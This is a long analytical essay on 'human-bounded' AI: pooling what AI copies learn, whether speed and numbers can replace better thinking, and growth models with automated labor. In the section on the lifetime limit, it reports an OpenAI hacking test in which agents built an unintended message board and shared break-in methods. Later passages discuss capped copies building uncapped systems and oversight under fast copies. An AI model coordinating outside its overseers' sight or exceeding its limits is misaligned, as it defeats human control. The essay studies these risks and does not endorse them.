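The agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem sent each other messages, so each agent knew only what it had worked out or read. Pooling instead combines what separate copies have learned so that every copy has all of it. If 10,000 copies of an AI each work for a year and merge what they learn without loss, every copy ends the year with 10,000 years of experience, far more than a person can gain in a lifetime.

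Pooling what copies learn is a separate multiplier from their speed and number because it makes each copy better at its work without adding labor. For example, a doctor who has 5,000 consultations a year would see a disease that turns up in one of every 100,000 consultations about once in 20 years. Ten thousand copies working at that pace would see about 500 cases in their first year, and each copy could learn from all of them.

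How often the copies pool what they learn also matters. If they wait until the end of the year, all 10,000 spend the year as beginners. If they pool every evening, each copy gains 10,000 working days of experience in a single day, which is a 40-year career at 250 days a year.

These figures are upper limits, because the thousandth customer with the same complaint teaches a worker very little. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in experience adds the same amount of skill. A person who goes from one year of experience to 40 over a career would gain 1.6 of those steps, while a copy that goes from one year to 10,000 would gain four, only 2.5 times as much.

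Developers have four main ways to pool experience.

| Route | What passes between copies | What gets lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weight updates | Changes to every number in the network | Lessons that only a few copies learned | Fast links between chips and continual training |
| Merging separately trained models | Each model's finished changes | Skills whose changes conflict | Training each model, since merging itself is cheap |
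| Retraining on transcripts | Records of what copies read, wrote and did | Anything nobody recorded, and sometimes older skills | Storage and a new round of training |
| Shared written memory | Notes and past cases | Skill that is hard to put into words | Extra text to read on every task |

### Averaging weight updates

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. To train a large model, developers put copies of it on many chips and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, and all of them then apply the average change, so they stay identical. If every copy handles the same amount of data, the result is the same as if one network had processed all the data in one step.

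Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers this kind of sharing a large advantage of digital minds over biological ones. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he contrasted it with education, in which one brain slowly learns to mimic what another produces. People cannot copy connection strengths from brain to brain because no two brains are wired the same way.

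In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. He said copies of a network can exchange trillions, which makes them "billions of times better than us at sharing information". His abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture gave a lower figure of millions of times.

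Both figures compare the capacity of two channels rather than the amount learned. An update cannot contain more about a day's work than the work itself did. Epoch AI's figure for human thought implies that a copy working at human speed produces about 180,000 words a day. At roughly one bit per character, that is about a million bits, which a person could pass on in 28 hours of talking. Listening to 10,000 colleagues one after another would take about 140 working years. The copies could instead send a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, over a 400-gigabit link in 40 seconds. On these assumptions, and leaving out the time needed to calculate the updates, sharing weights is about 25 million times as fast. Hinton's lower figure is therefore closer for this kind of work.

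Averaging dilutes lessons that only one copy learns, a drawback the bandwidth figures don't reflect. If one copy among 10,000 discovers that a supplier is forging invoices, its change to the weights counts for one ten-thousandth of the average. Much of the value of pooling comes from lessons that only one copy had the chance to learn, but averaging works best for those that many copies learn at once.

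### Merging models trained apart

Copies that work for months between updates no longer have the same weights. Developers can still combine them by taking each copy's total change since the common starting point and adding a scaled-down sum of the changes to the original:

new weights = original weights + c × (sum of the copies' changes)

With k copies, setting c to 1/k gives a simple average. The calculation takes little computing and needs none of the copies' data, but changes can cancel out. If one copy raised a weight by 0.3 to learn tax law and another lowered it by 0.3 to learn chemistry, averaging leaves the weight where it began, and both skills may suffer.

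Longer training makes this worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models trained for 2,048 steps were right 90.0% of the time on their own tasks, and those trained for 256 steps were right 88.4% of the time. But merging the less-trained models gave results about three points better with three common methods. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. Simple averaging worked best when each specialist was trained for a quarter to three-quarters of the length that was optimal for it alone. At five times the optimal length, the merged model lost 14 to 23 percentage points on average, and up to 45 in single fields such as mathematics.

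This is a serious problem for the idea of 10,000 merged careers, because the copies that learn the most from a year's work may be the hardest to merge. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to adjust each specialist before merging so that it keeps its own skill but behaves like the original model on the other specialists' tasks. Using larger models may also help. They merge better, according to *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), though this may be partly because larger models are better anyway. In those tests, merging six of the nine specialists was enough for about 90% of the measured gain, but we can't tell from nine models what would happen with thousands.

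### Retraining on the record

Developers can save what the copies read and wrote and train the next model on it, which avoids merging weights. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens a day per copy, 10,000 copies would produce about 600 billion tokens in a working year, only 4% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so anyone who could afford to run the copies could also afford the training.

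On Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (2024), Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, recounted the researcher Quintin Pope's argument that human cultures constantly lose knowledge and have to relearn it, whereas AI developers can keep all the old data and add more. Pope took this as a reason to doubt a sudden jump in AI ability, since early humans progressed rapidly once they could accumulate knowledge, which AI systems have been able to do from the start.

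Keeping all the data is not always possible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need repair. The models had to handle 25 product configurations over five years, and the machines generated too much sensor data for Bosch to store everything and retrain repeatedly. Training only on new data risks "forgetting", where a network gets worse at what it learned earlier. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. These were specialized prediction models, so the figure may not apply to general AI workers.

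Someone also has to judge what in the transcripts is worth learning. A record of 10,000 sales calls contains bad habits as well as good ones, and the results of a decision may not appear until long after the transcript ends.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving through experience. Most recent experiments with AI agents leave the model's weights unchanged and give the agent a written memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this a primary approach that still lacks a systematic method.

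In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents stored verdicts on their work and later corrections. With this memory, the language model Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed library of documents. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. Two models each benefited from the other's memory, whereas averaging weights works only if the networks have the same structure.

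A harder test gave less encouraging results. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) sets tasks that an agent can do well only by learning about a particular environment. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, which change halfway through, and scores higher for making fewer searches. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement from experience. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%, and purpose-built memory systems did no better than the plain history. Agents often kept an early mistaken belief even after feedback contradicted it. Every system tested stored its experience as text, so the results don't show how well agents would learn by changing their weights.

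Since then, researchers have made progress by sharing more selectively. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) mixed those tasks with banking customer service and compared several kinds of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 out of 1 with no memory, 0.17 with one history for everything, and 0.46 when another model sorted past work into groups and chose which group to use. Sorting also cost 65–72% less than the single history, because agents had less irrelevant text to read. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with the single history than with no memory.

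Experience may save time without improving the final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five agents worked on a series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. It compared agents that kept their earlier work with identical agents that started fresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced agents led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and three of the five experienced agents had fallen behind their fresh counterparts. Most comparisons used only one pair of runs, but the early lead appeared for all five agents.

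All these experiments last hours or days and involve far less experience than 10,000 working years. They show that agents in late 2026 can learn from experience and pass on some of what they learn, but they don't show anything close to lossless pooling.

### Patel's firm with a single memory

Patel thinks pooling what copies learn would change companies more than higher intelligence would. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines replacing Google's managers with copies of an AI as capable as Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. Pichai himself sees only filtered reports about a company of some 200,000 people. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. It could then base a new strategy on details that no human executive would hear about.

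Patel expects such a firm to use better methods than simple averaging, such as written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or precise edits to the weights. Precise edits would solve the problem of the lone copy that spots a forged invoice, but the merging experiments show that combining many changes without damage is hard. He gives only 25% odds that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In a footnote, he also suggests that AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because compressing a thought into a message helps turn information into insight. If so, much of the extra bandwidth would be of little use.

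On Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg applied a similar argument to capped AI. He thought that even if AI never gets much better than about 99% of people at any task, the world would still become "extremely crazy", because a million copies could coordinate closely, share information efficiently and run 10,000 times as fast. Patel broadly agreed but expected that learning to run an efficient firm of AIs would take many years, just as people took thousands of years to learn to run large organizations.

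### Private and local experience

The company running the copies often does not own what they learn. A copy that keeps the accounts of two competing breweries must not reveal one's prices to the other, and a hospital cannot let its patients' records spread to an AI developer's other customers. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep their data private. Patel expects data to become more valuable once skilled labor is easy to copy, because rivals could then match a firm's workers but not its specialized knowledge. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. Pooling may therefore work well inside large firms but poorly between them.

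Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, offers a partial solution. Each participant trains on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model's weights. But Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct the original data from those changes. Participants therefore need further protection, such as added noise, which makes the trained model less accurate.

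Some experience is useless or harmful elsewhere. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a coding agent can learn a rule for repairing one kind of error, store it in a shared memory, and then receive it as advice on unrelated repairs. Similarly, a shortcut that saves an hour in one company's database may give wrong answers in another's.

Pooling experience helps copies learn about rare events much more than about those that unfold over many years. Ten thousand copies that all work through 2027 see that year from 10,000 positions, but none of them sees how a 2027 decision turns out in 2035. A person with 30 years in banking, by contrast, may have lived through three recessions.

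### One lifetime as a limit

If copies of an AI pool what they learn, each copy can know more than a person could learn in a lifetime while still reasoning at human level. The system is human-bounded if the bound applies only to the quality of reasoning, but not if it also limits each copy's knowledge to what one person could learn.

If the cap means one lifetime's experience, it excludes every large language model. In a February 2026 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton said that a person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, while a large model has about 1% as many connections but thousands of times as much experience. Reading speeds give a similar ratio. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 375,000 years, or more than 9,000 working lives, to read Llama 3's training text. Yet Llama 3 could not do most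 people's jobs, so more than a lifetime's experience does not by itself make a system superhuman.

A looser version would count only what copies learn after they start work. Even then, a system can exceed a cap on competence while staying within a cap on reasoning. A medical AI that has seen 500 cases of the rare disease may diagnose it better than any living doctor, although each step of its thinking is ordinary. A defender can reply that doctors already draw on far more than one lifetime's experience when they consult a medical journal. This reply works well for written memory, since a colleague can look up the same article. It is weaker for averaged weights, because the system may be right without anyone being able to find the cases behind its judgment.

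The lifetime limit also protects people because a burglar who sets off an alarm and goes to prison does not teach every other burglar how the alarm works. Copies that pool what they learn could try 10,000 approaches, and all of them would learn from the one that succeeded. Philip and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which separate agents created a message board nobody had intended them to have and passed on ways to break into systems. Together they achieved things no single agent could, so a safety bound based on what one attacker can learn would have failed.

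### What a ban on pooling would cost

A developer could keep the lifetime limit by not letting copies pool what they learn. The copies would still supply as much labor and run as fast. The developer could also train one copy through a full career and then duplicate it, since each duplicate would have only that career's experience. For example, the limit would allow a thousand copies of an excellent surgeon, but not a surgeon who remembered a thousand careers.

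Under the ban, copies would lose the rare cases, the rapid spread of lessons and the connections between distant fields. How much this matters depends on the work. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, agents that started fresh took longer but achieved similar final results. Starting fresh would be a much greater handicap in work that depends on local facts, such as learning an unfamiliar database, or when all the copies could learn from one copy's mistake. For alignment research, the largest loss might be knowledge of failed experiments, which human scientists often leave unpublished.

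A complete ban would also rule out ordinary teamwork, because any useful message passes on something a copy has learned. A more practical rule would allow written notes that people can read but forbid merging weights or retraining on other copies' work. This would suit Conjecture's approach, which already relied on steps that users could inspect and correct. The rule could also limit each copy's notes to what a person could read in a working life, about 1.6 billion tokens at 250 words a minute. Ten thousand copies produce several hundred times that in a year, so they would have to choose what to keep. But a length limit restricts knowledge only loosely, because a few pages can record the results of years of work.

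## Whether speed and numbers can replace better thinking

Speed, copying and pooling all give an operator more human-level thinking. Whether this can replace better thinking depends on the disputed premise that enough human-level thought can achieve anything better thought can. If the premise is true, a capped system needs more time and hardware but can still achieve the same results. If it is false for some task, no amount of capped labor will accomplish it, and R, the amount at which a capped system becomes strategically relevant, may not exist.

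### A dog's thousand years

Vinge, who called fast human-level thought only weak superhumanity, asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He clearly expected that a thousand years of living as a dog would not add up to any human insight. Something like this experiment has already happened with many dogs instead of one fast one. People have kept dogs for at least 14,000 years, and the several hundred million alive today together live through more than half a million years of experience every day, but dogs have not developed arithmetic.

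The usual reply is that humans, unlike dogs, build on written knowledge. Most of what a dog learns is lost when it dies. An engineer can design a bridge with formulas that took earlier engineers two centuries to find, without being any cleverer than they were. A human-level mind that ran for a thousand years and kept good notes would therefore build on its earlier thinking rather than just repeat it.

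The strength of this reply depends on how much of human achievement comes from accumulated knowledge and how much from a better brain. Bostrom emphasizes the brain, noting that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers achieve far more than other animals without belonging to a large society. *Superintelligence 5* objects that even an isolated band inherits what earlier generations passed down by language. Both may be necessary, since a dog's brain cannot record knowledge for later generations. It is unclear whether there is another threshold above the human level, beyond which a mind understands things that people could never reach by accumulating knowledge.

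The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, so other minds could surpass them only in speed and memory. A related argument starts from the fact that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program step by step, and so can compute anything a computer can. Human error does not refute this argument, because groups can correct individual mistakes. If seven people each make independent mistakes on 5% of steps, their majority vote is wrong on only about 0.02% of steps.

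A better objection, from a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, is that a monkey with an unlimited computer would know that it wanted bananas but have no idea what to program. Being able to carry out a procedure doesn't mean being able to find one. People who carried out a superhuman program by hand would also be slow parts of a superhuman system, so if capped copies gained abilities this way, the group would no longer be capped.

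Even where speed can replace better thinking, the speedup needed may be very large. Another commenter gave the example of replacing a search method that takes about n² steps with one that takes about n log n. For a million items, the first method needs a trillion steps and the second about 20 million, so a thinker using the first would have to work 50,000 times as fast to keep up. For a billion items, it would have to work about 33 million times as fast.

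### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first building something else. Direct reach differs among the three forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence, for example, is best at tasks that divide into parts. Bostrom thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others.

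Chess is a small example of people reaching superhuman performance by building something that plays better than they do. None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but their machine did in 1997. Later programs are much stronger. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* cites a rating of 3745 for Stockfish 14 at about four seconds a move, while the best human ratings are below 2900. Engines and people play in separate rating pools, so their ratings are only roughly comparable.

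Human-bounded AIs could achieve better thinking indirectly by designing a more capable system, but this gives up the cap. If a million capped copies design a quality superintelligence, the cap no longer gives their operator any assurance of safety, because the new system isn't bound by it. Safety then depends on whether the copies solved alignment first. Operators could let the copies build narrow tools such as proof checkers and forbid general systems, but someone would have to decide which systems count as narrow tools.

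Equal indirect reach also concerns what is eventually possible, however long it takes. If capped copies would need 50 years to build a superintelligence and a rival will have one in five years, equal indirect reach is of little use. A defender of the cap therefore has to show that the direct reach of fast and numerous human-level minds is enough.

### What extra thinking time buys in chess

In chess, researchers can compare the same players with more and less time to think. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, and one rated 200 points above should score 76%.

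Regan (2018), in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, estimated the strength of chess players' moves by comparing them with those chosen by strong chess programs. Players' moves were about 200 rating points weaker with a quarter of the standard thinking time, or about 100 points for each halving. In the World Rapid Championships, which allow ten minutes less than the other rapid games Regan studied, they were 280 to 290 points weaker. Regan also thought it about right that a 25–30% cut in standard time would lower strength by only some 30 points. The table converts these figures, and several for chess engines, into points per doubling of time.

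| Player | Comparison | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Standard time against 25–30% less | 60–80 |
| Humans | Standard time against a quarter of it | 100 |
| Humans | Two kinds of rapid chess | 150 |
| Engines, 1982 | Computing power | 100 |
| Engines, later rule of thumb | Computing power | 70 |
| Top engines, 2026 | Speed | Almost 0 |

In the human figures, each doubling of thinking time seems to improve play less than the one before, though the figures come from different events and one is an informed guess. They are also averages, and Regan measured no drop in Magnus Carlsen's quality of play in the fast games that decided the 2018 world championship. That estimate had a margin of error of 190 points, and Regan accepted a reader's suggestion that weak resistance from an opponent can make the winner's moves look better than they are.

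If each doubling of thinking time adds g rating points, closing a gap of D points takes 2^(D/g) times as much thinking time. A club player rated 1500 is about 1,300 points below the best humans. At 100 points per doubling, the player would need about 8,200 times as long, or about eight working years for a game that normally takes two hours. At 70 points per doubling, the player would need about 390 working years. Nobody has measured gains over that many doublings, and the gains would probably shrink, so the time needed may be even longer.

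More time also helps less than an easier problem does. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examined how often players blundered in online games. A small increase in the share of available moves that were blunders affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in the time available. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because people think longest when they don't know what to do.

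The history of chess engines is harder to interpret. jack512, in *Computer Chess Strength*, recalls Ken Thompson's 1982 estimate that doubling computing power added about 100 rating points. Programmers later used 70 as a rule of thumb. In a test of the 2013 engine Houdini 3, the gain fell below 70 once the engine examined more than four million positions a move. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most* (2026), puts the gain for today's top engines at almost nothing. A reply to Blass explained that an engine already playing nearly perfectly has little left to gain, because extra time changes fewer and fewer of its moves.

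A mind can stop improving at a task because of its own limits or because the task has little left to discover. A dog would gain nothing from more time at chess for the first reason, and a top engine gains almost nothing for the second. If a million copies of an AI capped at human level stopped making progress on alignment, their operators might not be able to tell which reason applied.

### One champion against tens of thousands

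In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

Voting alone does not explain how well the crowd played. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd. For Kasparov's game, the organizers set up a public forum and recruited four young experts to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared record of every suggestion on the forum and the best answer to it. Strong grandmasters sent her ideas, and amateurs checked variations with chess programs. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

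The crowd still lost a game it could have drawn. Later computer analysis showed that its 54th move was the decisive mistake. Étienne Bacrot, another of the experts, had recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the crowd failed to recognize it as the right one, and more people voted for Krush's suggestion.

Later games had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand beat a team of about 70,000 players in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). A year later, a team of 143,000 held Carlsen to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They played a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so neither side could rely on memorized openings.

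TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team playing Carlsen cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, so only about 16,000 people voted on an average move. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell 700 votes short of being played. One of the team's five coaches said its discussions became more organized as members began looking for moves that might lose them the game and agreeing on replies in advance.

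None of these crowds beat the champion, though Carlsen also drew with one in 2002, at the age of 11. A draw is weak evidence of equal strength, because a cautious side can aim for one from the start. A commenter on Regan's post recalled that four people led by a grandmaster drew with the program AlphaZero by exchanging pieces as fast as they could. The crowds also included experts and, in 1999, computers, so the games do not show how much numbers alone contributed. They suggest that a well-organized crowd can play close to the level of the best individual. Whether a crowd can exceed that level matters more for a capped system, and these games include no example of it.

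### More scientists and harder discoveries

Science has grown in numbers far more than any chess team. The forum commenter's estimate that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 or more relied on unpublished data, but published research has also found a decline in output per researcher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress did not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, but it continued at a steady exponential rate, so the additional researchers were not useless, contrary to what the commenter's strongest claim implied.

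Growth models represent these diminishing returns with an idea production function. The formula alone does not show why returns diminish, but there are two main explanations.

One reason research may be getting harder is that scientists have already solved the easy problems, and each new result builds on a larger body of earlier work. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention and working in larger teams, as one would expect if each had more to learn before reaching the frontier.

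The other explanation is that science is badly organized. The commenter who made the count argued that researchers can read only so many papers and give most of their attention to work that is already famous. If so, a tenfold increase in papers may produce very few more that anyone notices. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, supports part of this argument. They studied about 90 million papers and found that when a field publishes more each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already well known, and new work is less likely to displace them. Effort can also be lost when several groups pursue the same discovery. In the race to find the structure of DNA, several groups were close behind Watson and Crick, so the losing teams' work brought the discovery forward by perhaps a few months.

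A critic of the organizational explanation argued that if adding scientists now achieves nothing, governments could cut science back to its size in the 1700s without slowing it down, which is hard to believe. Supporters ask why a much smaller Europe produced Newton while today's far larger population has not produced a thousand Newtons. But people choose that time and place because Newton lived there. Another commenter observed that each explanation fits the historical record, and that counting discoveries over time cannot settle the question.

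If poor organization is the main problem, copies of a capped AI could do much better than the same number of people. They could read obscure papers as well as famous ones, and because a copy doesn't need to finish a doctorate or renew a grant, it could spend years on a project that would probably fail. If the easy problems have run out, copies would face the same hard problems as people, and each further step would take more labor or better thinking. The heavy losses in AI teams as they grow suggest that copies have organizational problems too.

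### Three kinds of problem

Using many AIs helps most when answers are easy to check, as with formal proofs or attacks on a computer system. The strongest results from agent teams come from such tasks.

Other problems need long, unbroken thought, and for these, speed helps more than numbers. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone, before announcing a proof in 1993. The proof had a gap, which he took another year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. A team of 2,500 mathematicians probably could not have done those seven years of work in a day, because each idea depended on months of familiarity with the earlier ones. A single mathematician thinking 50 times as fast could have done it in about seven weeks.

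On some problems, no known amount of speed or numbers has helped. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how conscious experience arises from matter without agreeing on an answer. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought such questions might need tools from other sciences, and that people may already have answers they refuse to accept. In neither case would solving the problem require a better-than-human mind, so centuries of failure do not prove that human-level thought is insufficient.

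Problems can also leave this category, as the Navier–Stokes problem did when OpenAI's agents solved it with the equivalent of at most about 2,200 person-years of thought. Mathematicians may already have put a comparable amount of time into it, though nobody has counted. If so, the amount of labor alone does not explain the agents' success. Their ability was not capped at human level, so they may have thought better than most mathematicians. They may instead have cooperated better or started just after people had supplied a crucial idea.

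### Where the strategic tasks fall

No study has sorted the strategically important tasks in this way, so the evidence is indirect. Defensive security looks mostly like a problem with checkable answers. A copy of the AI that finds a flaw in a power grid's software can demonstrate it on a test system, and another copy can confirm that the repair blocks the attack. Showing that no other flaws remain is harder, but searching with more copies will usually leave fewer.

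Some alignment research also has answers that can be checked, such as looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. The central problem is harder to check because people have no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI system to pursue the goals they intend, so they have no checker that could pick the right answer out of a million. Experts also disagree about whether particular proposals would work, as the replies to Conjecture's plan show. A million copies might produce a sound plan and still choose another, just as the 1999 chess crowd passed over Bacrot's move.

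The remaining possibilities are that solving alignment takes long thought, or possibly something that no amount of human-level thought can supply. Few people worked on alignment full-time before the 2020s, so the lack of a solution is only weak evidence for the second possibility. Many copies of a human-level AI would still be useful for much of alignment if Christiano is right that AI systems can learn to judge one another's plans.

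If solving alignment mainly requires long, unbroken thought, a developer would do better with a few very fast copies than with a million at ordinary speed. But fast copies leave human supervisors less time to notice a mistake and intervene.

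## Economic growth when human-level labor is automated

Economies already run on human-level thinking, so AI capped at that level can add to output. It would also let the supply of labor grow through investment, as capital does. A firm can buy more delivery vans out of last year's profits, but a country that wants more drivers has to attract immigrants or wait about 20 years for children to grow up. In several economic models, removing this difference between labor and capital is enough to produce explosive growth, at 30% a year or more, without any machine smarter than a person.

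### Labor that money can buy

Economists often describe a country's output with the formula

Y = A × K^(1 − α) × L^α

Here Y is yearly output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is technology, which determines how much a given amount of capital and labor produces. The exponent α is labor's share of income, about 0.7. If a country doubles its capital but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), because extra capital is less useful without extra workers, as a second van is to a single driver. If the country doubles both capital and labor, output doubles.

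Capital grows when people invest part of what they produce. If they invest a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of capital = s × (Y / K) − δ

As capital grows while the workforce stays fixed, each new machine adds less output, so output per unit of capital (Y / K) falls. Growth slows until investment only replaces worn-out capital.

If firms can buy machines that do any worker's job, every input is a kind of capital. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, so the formula becomes Y = A × K. A firm that buys a new van can also buy a machine to drive it. The ratio Y / K therefore equals A however much capital there is, and growth no longer slows as capital accumulates.

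If a country produces half the value of its capital each year, invests 30% of output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear, its capital initially grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year. If people supply the labor, output growth starts at 3% a year, falls to 1.3% by the time capital has doubled, and stops when capital reaches about 4.8 times its starting level. If machines supply the labor, output keeps growing at 10% a year.

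### Research makes growth accelerate

So far technology has stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add research with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to research effort and to the ideas people already have:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^φ

- I is research effort, meaning the people, machines and materials that go into it.
- λ is the parallelization penalty, as for teams of AI copies, and is below 1 if added effort is partly wasted.
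- φ is how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Each doubling of research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^(λ/φ). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy imply that λ/φ is about 0.32, so doubling the effort improves technology by about 25%. As long as people do the research, this return is too small to speed up growth, because the number of researchers cannot keep doubling.

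If machines also do research, doubling their number doubles output directly and improves technology by 25%, so output rises about 2.5 times. The extra output then pays for the next doubling sooner. More generally, suppose that doubling all the inputs that output can buy multiplies production by 2^β before any gain in technology. Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1, which here means a β above 0.68, and full automation gives a β of about 1.

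The table continues the example. Its last column assumes that a fixed share of the machines does research and that technology keeps pace with their efforts.

| Capital, relative to the start | Output growth if people supply labor | If machines supply labor | If machines also do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10% | 24% |
| 8 | Never reached | 10% | 32% |
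| 16 | Never reached | 10% | 41% |

In the last column, growth passes 30% after about 13 years. In reality, technology would lag behind research effort, so growth would accelerate more slowly. Taken literally, the formula also leads to infinite output at a specific date, which is impossible. Some limit must eventually stop the acceleration, and people disagree about whether it would do so before growth reached 30%.

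Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that for most of history more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Growth of world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. With AI workers, extra output would again produce extra researchers.

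The early figures are rough guesses, but the theory explains why growth sped up for so long and then became steady. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Economists in the best survey he found expected much slower growth, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. The survey showed them only 20th-century data and did not ask about advanced AI.

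### How the main models reach high growth

Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which the population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. When people do all the jobs that need intelligence, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can fill any job, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

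Nearly all of that acceleration comes from cheaper hardware. If computer prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 4.3% even with machine workers. The model is conservative in assuming that doubling all inputs less than doubles output and that faster growth brings no extra discoveries. But it also assumes that capital never wears out and that factories can make any machine instantly.

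Aghion, Jones and Jones considered automated production and automated research separately in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If machines do all production while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising but stays finite. If machines do all research, output can become infinite in finite time, even if people still make the goods. This requires that ideas get harder to find only slowly. If production is not automated too, the ratio λ/φ, which is higher when ideas get harder to find more slowly, would have to exceed 1, about three times the estimate from Bloom's data.

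In the third example, an explosion can occur without complete automation. If firms can substitute one task for another fairly easily and the ratio is 0.32, an explosion requires machines to account for a little over three-quarters of both production and research.

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked whether AI labor alone could produce explosive growth if technology stopped improving. In their model, growth exceeds 30% if building an AI that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimated the cost at $15,000, from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess at the computing power of the brain. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough, as many countries do. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. But chip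 prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold difference in roughly eight years.

Epoch AI's *GATE* links economic growth to AI development. Investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more computing power. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, so building a given amount of capital in one year costs more than building it over ten. Without these costs, investors in the model could turn money into working data centers immediately.

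In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), computing power eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on. Output then rises in proportion to computing power, however slowly the human population grows. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labor's share of income falls towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), a discussion of the model, identifies as its main result that growth no longer depends on human labor.

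None of these models requires AI that thinks better than people. Growth in them comes from the ability to buy more labor, so capping each worker's competence does little to limit growth. But the system would have to supply labor on the scale of a whole economy. The United States alone has about 165 million workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought that all the world's hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent AIs. Human-bounded AI can therefore matter economically only if it supplies far more labor than any employer could hire, and critics doubt that the safety bound holds at that scale.

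### Weak links

A weak link is a task that nobody can speed up or automate and that limits everything depending on it. For example, an airline with unlimited pilots can't fly more planes than its ground crews can load.

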